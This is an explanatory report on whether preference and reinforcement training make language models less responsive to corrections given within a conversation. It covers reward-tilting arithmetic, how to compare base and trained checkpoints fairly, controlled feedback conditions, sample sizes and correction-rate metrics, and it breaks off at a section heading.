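# Do language models still respond to in-context feedback after preference or reinforcement training?

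## What it means for a trained model to respond to feedback

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Gemini, goes through several rounds of training before its public release. The later rounds make its answers more helpful and more often correct. People usually follow an answer with in-context feedback, which is information given within the conversation, such as a correction, a missing fact or an example of what they wanted. A useful model has to change its answer in response. Some researchers suspect that the training that improves a model's first answer can also make that answer harder to change.

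*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which a model repeats a wrong answer after a correct hint. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the leading behaviour of the solution u to a nonlinear differential equation as x − t grows large. The equation came from HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems that students wrote for a graduate class. Gemini assumed that u shrinks towards zero and answered −1/(x − t). A second model, acting as a teacher with access to the reference solution, replied that this assumption was probably the mistake. The hint was correct, since the right answer, 1 + 1/√(x − t), tends to 1. Gemini wrote "I think I should stick with my answer" and gave −1/(x − t) again. After another hint, it gave the same expression a third time, with no reasoning before it.

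The conversation doesn't show whether training caused this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had already completed all its usual training and nobody gave the same hint to an earlier version. Klissarov and colleagues compared it with a copy that they had trained further on conversations with a teacher, and that copy reached the right answer after two hints in its own conversation. Extra training can therefore help, but this doesn't show that the earlier training did harm. The second hint to the original model was also poor. It was to find a correction term that would cancel a small leftover error in −1/(x − t), but such a term leaves the leading behaviour unchanged, so only the first repetition is a clear failure.

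Better evidence would come from giving a model the same problem, wrong answer and hint before and after a round of training. If only the earlier version changes its answer, the training is the likely cause. Even then, the result has two different explanations, and seeing why takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### The rounds of training

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text without really answering questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with state governors, a treaty on plant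 varieties and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on carefully chosen questions and answers. This raises the probability the model gives to one target answer for each prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if nothing limited this, a sufficiently flexible model would give the target answer a probability of one on every training prompt.

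In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. Lambert notes that, as a side effect, the probability of both answers often falls, with the rejected one falling further.

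The newest of these methods replaces preference judgements with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final number with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and usually 0 if it isn't. The model samples several answers to each question, and the updates favour the ones that passed. Developers may train on the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. When each reward depends on one answer to one prompt, the method is called single-turn reinforcement learning (single-turn RL).

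Standard RLHF has the same single-turn structure. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. The prompt may contain earlier dialogue, so a training set can include corrections. But the reward never depends on what the model does after somebody replies to the answer it has just given, so any effect on the model's responsiveness is a by-product of the training.

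Developers run these rounds one after another, so "before training" is ambiguous. In this report, the starting model is the one a given round began with, whether a base model or one already instruction-tuned, and the trained model is the one that round produced. Reinforcement learning papers call either one a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers.

### Learning with fixed weights

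Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A conversation doesn't change them, but the model can still pick up something new partway through, because it computes each token from all the text so far. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few invented words with their translations can often continue the pattern, even though no such words appeared in training.

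How models learn from context is still largely unknown, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives one exact description for the transformer block, the repeating unit of current language models. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from earlier text and passes it to a small feed-forward network. Running the block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context after a small change to the feed-forward network's weights. The context therefore acts like a weight update that lasts only while the text is present.

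*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the idea that a model can learn while its weights stay fixed to work on "fixed-weight learning" by Cotter, Conwell and Younger in the 1990s. The review also explains why training a model to predict text should produce this ability. At every step the model makes a guess and then receives the true next token as input, like a learner who is told the right answer after each attempt. If the ability comes from that constant practice, long training on isolated questions might weaken it, though the review's account doesn't imply that it must.

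### Two senses of plasticity

Neuroscientists mostly use "plasticity" to mean the way experience changes the connections between nerve cells. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, connect the term with the "stability–plasticity dilemma" that Carpenter and Grossberg described in the 1980s. The dilemma is that a system has to stay open to significant new events without losing what it has already learned.

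Machine learning researchers borrowed the word "plasticity" for artificial networks. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define it as a network's ability to change its predictions quickly in response to new information. In their field, the new information is training data and the change happens in the weights, so the term refers to weight plasticity. A survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measures its loss by comparing a network trained on a series of tasks and then a final task with a fresh network trained only on the final task. The loss of plasticity is how much worse the first network performs. For language models, Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, uses the word for how fast a model learns from further training. Schulz observes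 that ordinary evaluations miss this, because two models that give identical answers get identical scores even if further training would change them differently.

In February 2026 Klissarov and colleagues applied the term "in-context plasticity" to language models. They cited the definition of plasticity used in reinforcement learning and remarked that researchers seldom study it beyond weight updates. They suggested that the repeated answers may reflect a lack of in-context plasticity, which is the extent to which a model changes its answers in response to in-context feedback while its weights stay fixed. Acknowledging the feedback without changing the answer does not count. In another of their conversations, Gemini acknowledged that the teacher had asked it to look elsewhere, then wrote that it would keep its previous form of solution.

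A model could change easily with further training but respond little to feedback in its prompt, or the reverse. For example, a few hundred training steps might change its behaviour greatly while a hint in the prompt has no effect.

Abel and colleagues supply a definition broad enough for both settings. They measure plasticity as the information that flows from what an agent observes to what it does:

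plasticity = max over environments of I(observations → actions)

The quantity I is positive exactly when, at some step, knowing the observations reduces the uncertainty about the next action. The formula does not involve weights, so it applies to a model in conversation. An agent scores zero if it produces the same distribution of actions whatever it observes, or if the observations in its environment could not have been different. In practice, a single transcript with a single hint therefore cannot measure a response. A tester has to vary the feedback, at least by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. High plasticity in this sense is not necessarily good, because a model that abandons a right answer after a false hint is also responding to what it observes.

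### What a reward does to the odds

Preference training and much reinforcement learning try to raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from where it started. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the model in training, and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The objective is to choose π so as to maximise

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is a measure of drift. It averages, over the answers that π produces, the logarithm of how much more probable π makes each answer than π₀ did. The number β sets the pressure, and a large β makes drift cheap. (Lambert, like many others, multiplies the penalty by β instead, so a large β in that notation means a cautious run.)

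The best possible π has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so each answer must offer the same balance of reward against drift. That means r(x, y) − (1/β) · log(π/π₀) takes the same value for every answer to a given prompt. Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(β × reward). In the words of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), training preserves the original policy while "exponentially tilting it by the reward". Papers often call π₀ the base policy, even when it has already had instruction tuning.

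For two answers A and B, Z cancels, so the trained model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(β × the reward gap). Suppose the starting model finds A and B equally likely, the reward favours A by 1, and β is 3. The trained model then prefers A by exp(3), or about 20 to 1. Suppose a hint in the prompt then shifts the starting model from even odds to 9 to 1 for B. If the hint doesn't change the reward gap, the trained model still prefers A, but only by about 2.2 to 1.

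The odds of B rose by the same factor in both models, so their responses are identical in log-odds. A tester who looks only at the most likely answer sees the starting model settle on B, while the trained model appears not to have reacted. Comparing probabilities is also misleading, though less so, because B gains 40 percentage points in the starting model (from 50% to 90%) and only about 26 in the trained one (from 5% to 31%). These differences arise because the trained model has a stronger prior, meaning a stronger preference before it receives any feedback.

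The same arithmetic applies to models that reason at length. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every chain of reasoning that ends in A gets the same multiplier, so the odds between the two final answers shift in the same way.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the reward gap between A and B is the same with and without the hint. The gap can change because the prompt x includes the conversation. If the reward favoured B whenever a hint pointed to B, the effects of the reward and the hint would multiply, and the trained model would prefer B by about 180 to 1. If the gap in favour of A grew when the hint appeared, the trained model would be less sensitive to context than the starting model. With β at 3, a rise in the gap from 1 to about 1.37 halves the trained model's response in log-odds, so a hint that multiplies the starting model's odds of B by 9 multiplies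 the trained model's odds by only 3. Single-turn RL may never include a prompt with a hint, in which case the objective does not constrain the model's response to such prompts, and that response depends on how the learned preference generalises.

Several hints in a row bring out the difference. These are the odds between A and B, if each hint has the same force as the one before:

| Hints | Starting model | Trained, stronger prior only | Trained, stronger prior and half the sensitivity |
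|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 20 to 1 for A | 20 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 9 to 1 for B | 2.2 to 1 for A | 6.7 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 81 to 1 for B | 4 to 1 for B | 2.2 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 729 to 1 for B | 36 to 1 for B | 1.3 to 1 for B |

After one hint, the two trained models give the same most likely answer, so a test that stopped there could not tell them apart. Real hints have less regular effects than these. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which also treats context as evidence weighed against a prior, finds that the evidence from examples in a prompt grows more slowly than the number of examples. It also shows roughly what a changed prior looks like. Pushing a model's internal activations towards or away from a concept shifted the learning curve sideways but left its shape much the same, so the model needed fewer or more examples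 to reach the same point.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and actual training runs stop before reaching it or optimize a different objective. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. For those models, the better guide is the formula's limit as β grows, where the probability of every answer with less than the top reward goes to zero. No ordinary hint could then lead the model to give one of those answers, and its outputs would not show whether it had a very strong prior or was completely insensitive to feedback.

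Models tend to resist context more when their priors are strong, at least for facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports tests of five models with prompts that contradicted something they had learned in training. When both the learned fact and the contradicting text could influence the answer, each one-unit increase in the log of a fact's popularity cut the odds of following the text by 31–40%. The Llama model followed the text about 85% of the time for the least certain facts and 54% of the time for the most certain. These comparisons are between facts within the same model, so they don't show how post-training changes a model's response to context.

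Dierking and colleagues draw a related distinction for opinions and values. Their "default collapse" means that a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective. Their "steerability loss" means that instructions to adopt another perspective become less effective, so the same result requires stronger prompting or can't be reached by prompting at all. They write that neither implies the other, and that a model can favour one view by default while remaining fully steerable. But in the odds example, a stronger prior alone would also make stronger prompting necessary. Training may produce a stronger prior, weaker sensitivity or both, and a count of unchanged answers does not distinguish between these. To separate them, one can measure the odds in the starting model and the trained model, with and without the feedback, or increase the strength of the feedback until each model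 changes its answer.

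## Setting up a fair comparison between base and trained models

Measuring those odds requires a starting model and a trained model that can both follow the conversation. Developers don't always publish the exact model that a round of training started from, and a base model may not follow the conversation format. Either problem can be mistaken for a change in responsiveness.

### Choosing the two models

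The easiest pair to find is a released base model and its instruct version, which is trained for chat. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 such pairs on how well they predicted people's decisions in bargaining and other games. They wrote that pairing models from the same provider isolates the effect of alignment, by which they mean post-training. But it isolates only the combined effect of post-training, because the two models may differ by instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, each with its own data, and only the instruct model has been trained on the chat format. If the instruct model doesn't respond to a hint, the pair can't show which of these differences is responsible.

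The base model that developers release may not be the one they started from when they trained the instruction-tuned model. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of 21 checkpoints from seven model lines, gives two examples. Developers built the instruction-tuned InternLM2 from InternLM2-Base, while the similarly named InternLM2-7B had extra pretraining. The instruction-tuned SmolLM2 came from a long-context version, not the base model its developers published.

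Some developers release a checkpoint after every training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several such series, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 1B, which has a base model, an instruction-tuned model, a DPO model and two reinforcement learning models. Comparing consecutive checkpoints narrows the cause of a difference to one stage. It also avoids most formatting problems, because every checkpoint from instruction tuning onward has learned the chat format. For a question about preference or reinforcement training, the instruction-tuned checkpoint is usually a better baseline than the base model.

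Each stage still uses its own data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 checkpoints that share the Olmo 3 7B base. In the Instruct line, the DPO data included multi-turn conversations, so a change at that stage could come from training on follow-up messages. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. Two later versions, for maths and code, had more training steps, and comparing them with the earlier versions comes closest, among these releases, to varying only the amount of training.

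Training one's own models gives the best evidence about cause, because the runs can differ in a single setting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows this is feasible. Its researchers reran OLMo 2 1B's later training from public checkpoints and data, alongside a control with the same post-training settings, and saved a checkpoint every 500 updates during DPO and every 200 steps during reinforcement learning. A tester could use the same recipe and change only the number of steps or the strength of the reward. Chance also affects training, so each condition needs more than one run. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned their main model three times with different random seeds.

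A run with random rewards is another useful control. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, random rewards raised Qwen 2.5 Math 7B's score on a maths benchmark by 15.8 points, compared with 24.6 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models did not show this effect. A result from one model family may therefore be specific to that family.

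### Getting a base model to hold a conversation

A tester has to give a base model a conversation to continue. Testers usually write a few sample exchanges with labels such as "Question" and "Answer", add the new question, and stop the model when it starts writing another question. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) did this with the base version of Llama 2 13B, using about nine examples chosen for their similarity to each test question. A GPT-4 judge preferred the base model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 78.4% of the time, up from 11.4% without examples. It preferred the answers of Llama 2's chat version 84.1% of the time.

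Those were single questions, and feedback arrives in a second turn. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge model scores an answer and then the answer to a follow-up, each out of 10. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model and prompt | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
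| Base, no examples | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| Base, three one-turn examples | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Base, with three two-turn examples added | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| Instruct | 8.27 | 7.73 |

The prompted base model lagged most on the second turn, and using two-turn examples closed more than half of that gap. With only one-turn examples, GPT-4's base version scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. A base model could therefore appear unresponsive just because its prompt had no two-turn examples.

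More recent base models do better, at least on single questions. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), four of five base models beat their instruct versions at medical calculations when the prompt contained one worked example. But adding examples raised the score in only five of the ten pairings of base model and benchmark. A 3B Llama improved from 57% to 74% on school maths but fell from 62% to 46% on the medical problems.

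Sample exchanges can also teach the behaviour under test. If the assistant accepts a correction in every example, the base model may copy that. A balanced set would include one where the assistant keeps a right answer after a false correction. The trained model should see the same examples in at least one condition. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the base model's prompt had two worked examples and the instruct model's had none, so any difference between the models mixes the effects of training and the examples.

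### Trying several templates

A chat template is the wording and special markers placed around each message. Some base models can't read these markers. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) found that one base model's internal representations of two chat markers were exactly zero, because training on them began only at the instruct stage. The paper concluded that the model's low score under a template with those markers reflected "a missing interface".

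Even a readable template can distort a comparison. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 0.0 with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work, 23.8 with four worked examples, 26.5 with Qwen's own template and 38.2 with the question alone. Someone who used only the R1 template would attribute almost all of the trained model's score to later training. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined to their answers, which would make it less of a pure base model.

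This has probably affected published results. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting models' scores reported in seven reinforcement learning papers with scores from standardised tests. Most of the papers reported scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested starting model. A commenter objected that a better test might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting everything would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models weren't available.

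A fair comparison runs both models under every template. Shapira and colleagues did a version of this. With each model in its usual format, base models won 9.7 comparisons for every one they lost. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. Format alone therefore does not explain the base models' advantage, though it may have enlarged it.

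Each model's main score should come from its best template, since a poor template can hide a real decline after training if it is used for the starting model, or create a false one if it is used for the trained model. The tester should choose templates on a separate set of problems, based on how often the model gives a readable, relevant answer. Choosing the template with the highest correction rate on the test problems would partly reward luck. A shared template is enough for two checkpoints that already know the same chat format. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) took this approach and checked every prompt by converting it to tokens and back.

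### What to say after the first answer

A model may correct itself after a hint without using the hint. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen trained models up to ten attempts at each problem. Accuracy on olympiad maths rose by 36.9 points when each model had feedback from the best teacher available to it, and by 20.7 points when the models were only asked to revise their solution.

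Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, found that explanations mattered even less. They asked models to play students who had made an arithmetic mistake. Qwen3-4B reached the right answer 94% of the time after feedback on the actual mistake, 93% after feedback on a different mistake and 92% after hearing only that the answer was wrong. The model could presumably solve these problems anyway, so a useful test needs harder ones.

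Five replies to the same first answer separate these possibilities:

| Reply | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| "Please solve the problem again" | Improvement from another attempt |
| "That is wrong" | Improvement from the verdict alone |
| Explained correction, without the final answer | The main condition, for comparison with the others |
| False correction, equally long and confident | Changes made in response to any correction, good or bad |
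| Irrelevant text of equal length, then "Please solve the problem again" | Effects of a longer or different prompt |

The retry prompt should be worded neutrally and follow right and wrong answers alike. Cupiał and colleagues asked for "a corrected solution", and only after wrong answers, which reveals that the first answer was wrong. The irrelevant text is worth including because *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4%.

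All five replies should branch from one stored answer, as they do in *AdaTutor* (2026), a study of simulated students. Otherwise the groups may differ before the feedback starts. In Cupiał and colleagues' results on visual puzzles, Gemma 4 31B's first-answer accuracy works out to 10.5% in the retry condition and 53.3% when it wrote its own feedback, a gap that feedback can't explain because the model hadn't received any yet. For the comparison between models, both should also receive the same wrong answers, half written by each model.

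### Leaks, sampling and answer checking

A teacher that knows the solution may give it away. Klissarov and colleagues searched their teachers' messages for the answer, had a judge model read them, and found leaks in 0.3% of cases. Cupiał and colleagues found leaks in at most 5% of messages, with lower rates when the teacher hadn't seen the answer. If 5% of messages leaked independently, 37% of nine-message conversations would contain a leak. The simplest protection is to write the feedback once, remove the leaks and give both models the same text. An extra condition that reveals the answer is also useful, because a model that can't repeat an answer it has just been given probably can't follow the format.

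Both models should be sampled at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. For a choice between two single tokens, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, and so doubles the apparent response to a hint. At temperature zero, a model gives only one answer, so the odds can't be estimated from its samples. Zhao and colleagues found that the quality of base models' output depended heavily on sampling settings while the instruct model's barely changed, which complicates the comparison. A second run at a lower temperature would show whether the result depends on the temperature chosen.

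One round of feedback is enough for the main result. In Cupiał and colleagues' tests, one round produced 30–58% of the improvement seen over ten attempts, and the first five attempts produced 71–87%. Longer conversations help separate a strong prior from weak sensitivity, but *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports that a full dialogue history, while helping models preserve correct work, made them worse at reasoning beyond what the feedback stated. The base and trained models should therefore see the same amount of history, with enough room left for the base model's sample exchanges.

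Answer checking can also favour one model. A base model may give the right number and then invent the user's next message, and a program that reads the last number would mark the answer wrong. Cupiał and colleagues accepted a maths answer if either of two checkers accepted it, and they warned that a very large improvement on the second attempt may only mean the model fixed its formatting.

### How many problems to use

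The two models should answer the same problems, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. For each problem, take the share of right answers after the explained correction and subtract the share after a plain retry. Then subtract the starting model's result from the trained model's. Call this difference d. With n problems and a standard deviation s between them, the 95% confidence interval is

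mean of d ± 1.96 · s/√n

This is the paired standard error from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), applied to a difference between gains. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ requires about 7.8 · s²/δ² problems. If s is 0.5, 400 problems are enough to detect a difference of 7 percentage points.

Repeated sampling reduces s. Each d combines four proportions, and with one sample for each, sampling noise alone can give a standard deviation of up to 1. With eight samples, the maximum is 0.35. But answers to the same problem tend to be similar, so eight of them can't be counted as eight separate problems. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a plan that treated 13 repeats of each of 36 tasks as independent, although the similarity between repeats made the variance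 2.4 to 12.4 times larger than the plan assumed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, avoids this mistake by resampling whole problems. With fewer than a few hundred problems, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired Bayesian interval instead of the formula above.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the model has kept its responsiveness, since the test may have been too small to detect a loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible. It also compares a model with itself, where there should be no effect, and includes cases with a known effect.

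### A protocol for Olmo 3

1. **Models.** Use Olmo 3 7B Instruct-SFT as the starting model and Instruct-DPO as the trained model. Then compare Instruct-DPO with the final Instruct model. Repeat the test on Tülu 3 8B, which comes from a different base.
2. **Problems.** Collect 500 hard maths problems with checkable answers, preferably newer than the training data. Use 100 to choose the template and estimate s, and keep 400 for the test.
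3. **First answers.** Store one wrong answer to each problem, half from each model. Store right answers too where possible, for the neutral retry and the false correction.
4. **Feedback.** Have a third model write one explained correction and one false correction per wrong answer, and a false correction for each right answer. Search for leaks automatically, then read 50 messages.
5. **Runs.** Sample eight answers per reply at temperature 0.7, with the same output limit for both models. For the wrong answers, this takes 16,000 samples per model.
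6. **Checking.** Count unreadable answers separately, and check 50 outputs from each model by hand.
7. **Controls.** Run the starting model twice and compare the runs, which should show no difference beyond chance. Then replace half of the trained model's answers to the explained correction with its retry answers. This halves its measured gain, and the test should detect the drop if the original gain was large enough.
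8. **Result.** Report the mean of d with its interval, and the scores for all five replies. Conclude that the measured gain fell if the whole interval is below zero, and that any change was small if the whole interval lies within a limit set beforehand, such as 10 points either way. If neither is true, add problems. If both are true, report a small loss.

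## Separating a better first answer from better use of feedback

A tester who follows that protocol has a score for each of the five replies. There are several ways to combine these scores, and depending on which one the tester uses, the same answers can make either model look more responsive to feedback.

Suppose a base model and a trained model each attempt 200 problems and get one explained correction on every problem they fail. The base model solves 60 problems at first and then fixes 56 of the other 140. The trained model solves 120 and then fixes 24 of the other 80. Six scores describe the result:

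| Score | Calculation | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy, a | right at first ÷ all problems | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy after k feedback turns, Aₖ (here k = 1) | right by then ÷ all problems | 58% | 72% |
| Raw gain | Aₖ − a | 28 points | 12 points |
| Correction rate, c | fixed ÷ wrong at first | 40% | 30% |
| Share of the attainable gain, with ceiling U | (Aₖ − a) ÷ (U − a) | 56% | 60% |
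| Effect of feedback | fixed after feedback − fixed after a plain retry | 6 problems | 16 problems |

The fifth row assumes that only 160 of the 200 problems are solvable with this feedback, so U is 80%. The sixth row uses 70 problems that both models failed, and the tester also tried a plain retry on them. The base model is ahead on raw gain and correction rate, and the trained model is ahead on everything else.

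Studies count turns differently. Here k is the number of feedback messages, so k = 0 means the first answer. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) count attempts in *Seq@K*, so their Seq@5 score allows five attempts and at most four feedback messages. Their score is also cumulative, so a problem stays solved once any attempt succeeds. A score based on the latest answer can fall, because a model may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

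### Ceilings and lost answers

A model's raw gain can't exceed the share of problems it first got wrong, which is 70 points for the base model and 40 for the trained one. If a model keeps all its right answers, its raw gain after one turn is (1 − a) · c, where a is its first-answer accuracy and c is the share of wrong answers it corrects. If both models had the base model's 40% correction rate, the base model would gain 28 points and the trained model 16, purely because the trained model has fewer wrong answers to correct.

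*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result after fine-tuning the coding model GLM-4.7-Flash on 260 examples. The starting and fine-tuned models each attempted 26 C++ tasks four times and received the test results after a failure. Feedback raised the starting model's success rate from 1.9% to 17.3% and the fine-tuned model's from 36.5% to 46.2%. The gain was smaller after fine-tuning, at 9.6 percentage points instead of 15.4, but the share of initial failures corrected after feedback was nearly the same, at 15.2% instead of 15.7%. However, the two models had different prompts, and the fine-tuned model's prompt included extra information derived from the tests.

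The correction rate allows for the number of failures, but it ignores right answers that a model gives up. The full accounting is

accuracy after feedback = a · (share of right answers kept) + (1 − a) · c

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both parts for 11 models by asking each question again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 59.2% both times, and GLM4-9B-Chat went from 63.5% to 64.6%. Mistral changed very little, but GLM4 lost about 10.6 points by changing right answers to wrong ones and gained about 11.7 by correcting wrong ones. Total accuracy makes both models look unresponsive because GLM4's losses and gains nearly cancel.

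A model that gets more answers right at first also has more that revision can make wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, five models reviewed their own answers, improving 233 and making 342 worse. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer of their first answers were correct.

Yang and colleagues proposed a score that corrects for first-answer accuracy, a. It places the second accuracy on a scale from a² to 2a − a². The top of the scale is the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds if all problems are equally hard. They designed the score for models that revise without outside help, and informative feedback can raise the second accuracy above the top of the scale. The base model in the example would score 1.17, although the scale's maximum is 1.

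Some problems have a wrong reference answer or misleading feedback, which also limits how much a model can improve. The share of the attainable gain accounts for this limit. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models with a "target accuracy", the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback successfully. They classified the questions that Claude 3.7 still failed after ten rounds on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and attributed 28% of these failures to poor feedback.

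If the ceiling is 100% and the model keeps its right answers, the share of the attainable gain achieved after one turn equals the correction rate. A lower ceiling raises this share for both models, but raises it more for the model with the better first answers. In the 200-problem example, the trained model has the larger share when fewer than 165 problems are solvable. A tester should therefore set the ceiling by reading the problems and the feedback before seeing either model's corrections.

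### Which problems are left

Each model gets feedback on its own failures, and a stronger model's failures tend to be harder. Sorting the 200 problems by who solved them first shows how much this matters:

| First answers | Problems | Fixed by base | Fixed by trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | – | – |
| Only trained right | 70 | 36 | – |
| Only base right | 10 | – | 4 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 20 | 20 |

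The two models did equally well on the 70 problems that both failed at first. The base model had a higher correction rate overall because it also fixed 51% of another 70 problems, which the trained model had solved on its first try.

The general formula makes the cause clear. Suppose a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and after a failure it corrects its answer with probability cᵢ. In Yang and colleagues' definition, the overall correction rate is

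c = Σ(1 − pᵢ)cᵢ / Σ(1 − pᵢ)

The average c weights each problem in proportion to how often the model fails it. If training raises pᵢ on the problems that are easiest to correct, those problems nearly drop out of the average, so c falls even though no cᵢ has changed.

This may explain the "accuracy-correction paradox" described in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026). Li asked three models to check their wrong answers to school maths problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which had solved 94% of the problems, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5, which had solved 66%, fixed 45 of 168 (27%). Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, and reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, against 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, and the confidence intervals for the two correction rates overlap (6–35% for DeepSeek and 20–34% for GPT-3.5). Stronger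 models make fewer errors on the same problems, so estimates of their correction rates are less certain.

Giving both models the same failures separates their use of feedback from the quality of their first answers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test with 191 conversations that had reached a failed tool call, 100 from a base model and 91 from a version trained with reinforcement learning. Both models continued every conversation by one step. The reinforcement learning model corrected 41.4% of the errors and the base model 27.2%. The training rewarded whole series of actions, so we can't infer from this result what single-turn reinforcement learning would do.

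Drawing errors from both models matters because models may treat their own mistakes differently from those of others. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models produced 179.5% more correction words, such as "But" or "However", on one set of maths problems when the error came from outside. Jiang and colleagues also found little overlap between the questions on which different models resisted feedback, so a tester can't assume that the same problems are hard for every model.

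### What feedback adds to a retry

Even on shared failures, a correction rate includes problems the model would have fixed without feedback. Suppose a plain retry fixes 14 of the 70 shared failures for the base model and 4 for the trained model. Each model fixed 20 with feedback, so feedback added 6 corrections for the base model and 16 for the trained model. Feedback therefore helped the trained model more, even though the base model had the higher correction rate on its own failures.

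Seventy problems are too few to be sure of this. The two effects differ by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 33 if the four counts are independent. About 240 shared failures would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The baseline recovery rate to subtract is sometimes small. *Think2Listen* (2026) reports that an audio question-answering model corrected 37.5% of its failures when it received verified feedback and only about 4% when it answered again with the original feedback, a net gain of 33.3 points.

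The trained model may have scored low on retries because it repeated its answers. A user who can only ask for another attempt would do better with the base model on those 70 problems.

A retry with the failed answer in view also differs from a fresh attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best strategy with access to past failures is at least as good as the best one without, since it can always ignore them. Real models don't necessarily follow the best strategy. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that seeing a failed tool call and its error message made all six small models tested more likely to write exactly the same call again. When each model always chose its most likely output, it repeated the failed call on 19% of items, though it had never produced that call beforehand. Most of the effect came from having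 the call in the conversation, and very little came from the error message. If the control is a fresh attempt, the measured effect of feedback includes this tendency to copy, so the measured effect can be negative.

### Luck in the first answer

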